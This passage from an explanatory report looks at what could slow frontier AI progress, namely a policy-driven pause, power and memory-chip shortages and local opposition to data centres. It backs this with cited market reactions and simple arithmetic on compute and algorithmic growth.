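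A much longer pause could still affect funding. Technology shares fell after Amodei called for slower development in September and other AI executives agreed, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Chip shares recovered within about a week, so investors apparently did not expect a lasting slowdown. If governments enforced one for years, companies would have less reason to buy chips, and frontier capability would stall for political rather than technical reasons.

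### Shortages of power and memory

A shortage of electricity or chips could slow progress even if money were plentiful. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. The lower figure alone might be mistaken for a sign of falling demand.

Local opposition makes the power problem worse. In the November elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres favoured restrictions, by JM Financial's count. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the American capacity expected to open in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

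Memory chips hold a model's weights and working data while it runs. Demand from data centres has pushed up their price, and revenue at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix rose 328 percent. If memory makes up 30 percent of a server's cost and the price of memory doubles, the server costs 30 percent more, and the same budget buys 23 percent fewer servers. Spending can therefore keep rising while computing power grows more slowly, although methods that let models run with less memory, such as Google's TurboQuant, would offset some of this effect.

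Shortages would probably slow the growth in capability rather than halt it. Training computation grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a threefold gain, for a combined 15-fold increase. If shortages reduced the growth in computation to twofold, the combined increase would be sixfold, which is about a third slower on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown could be larger, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only when computation grows too.
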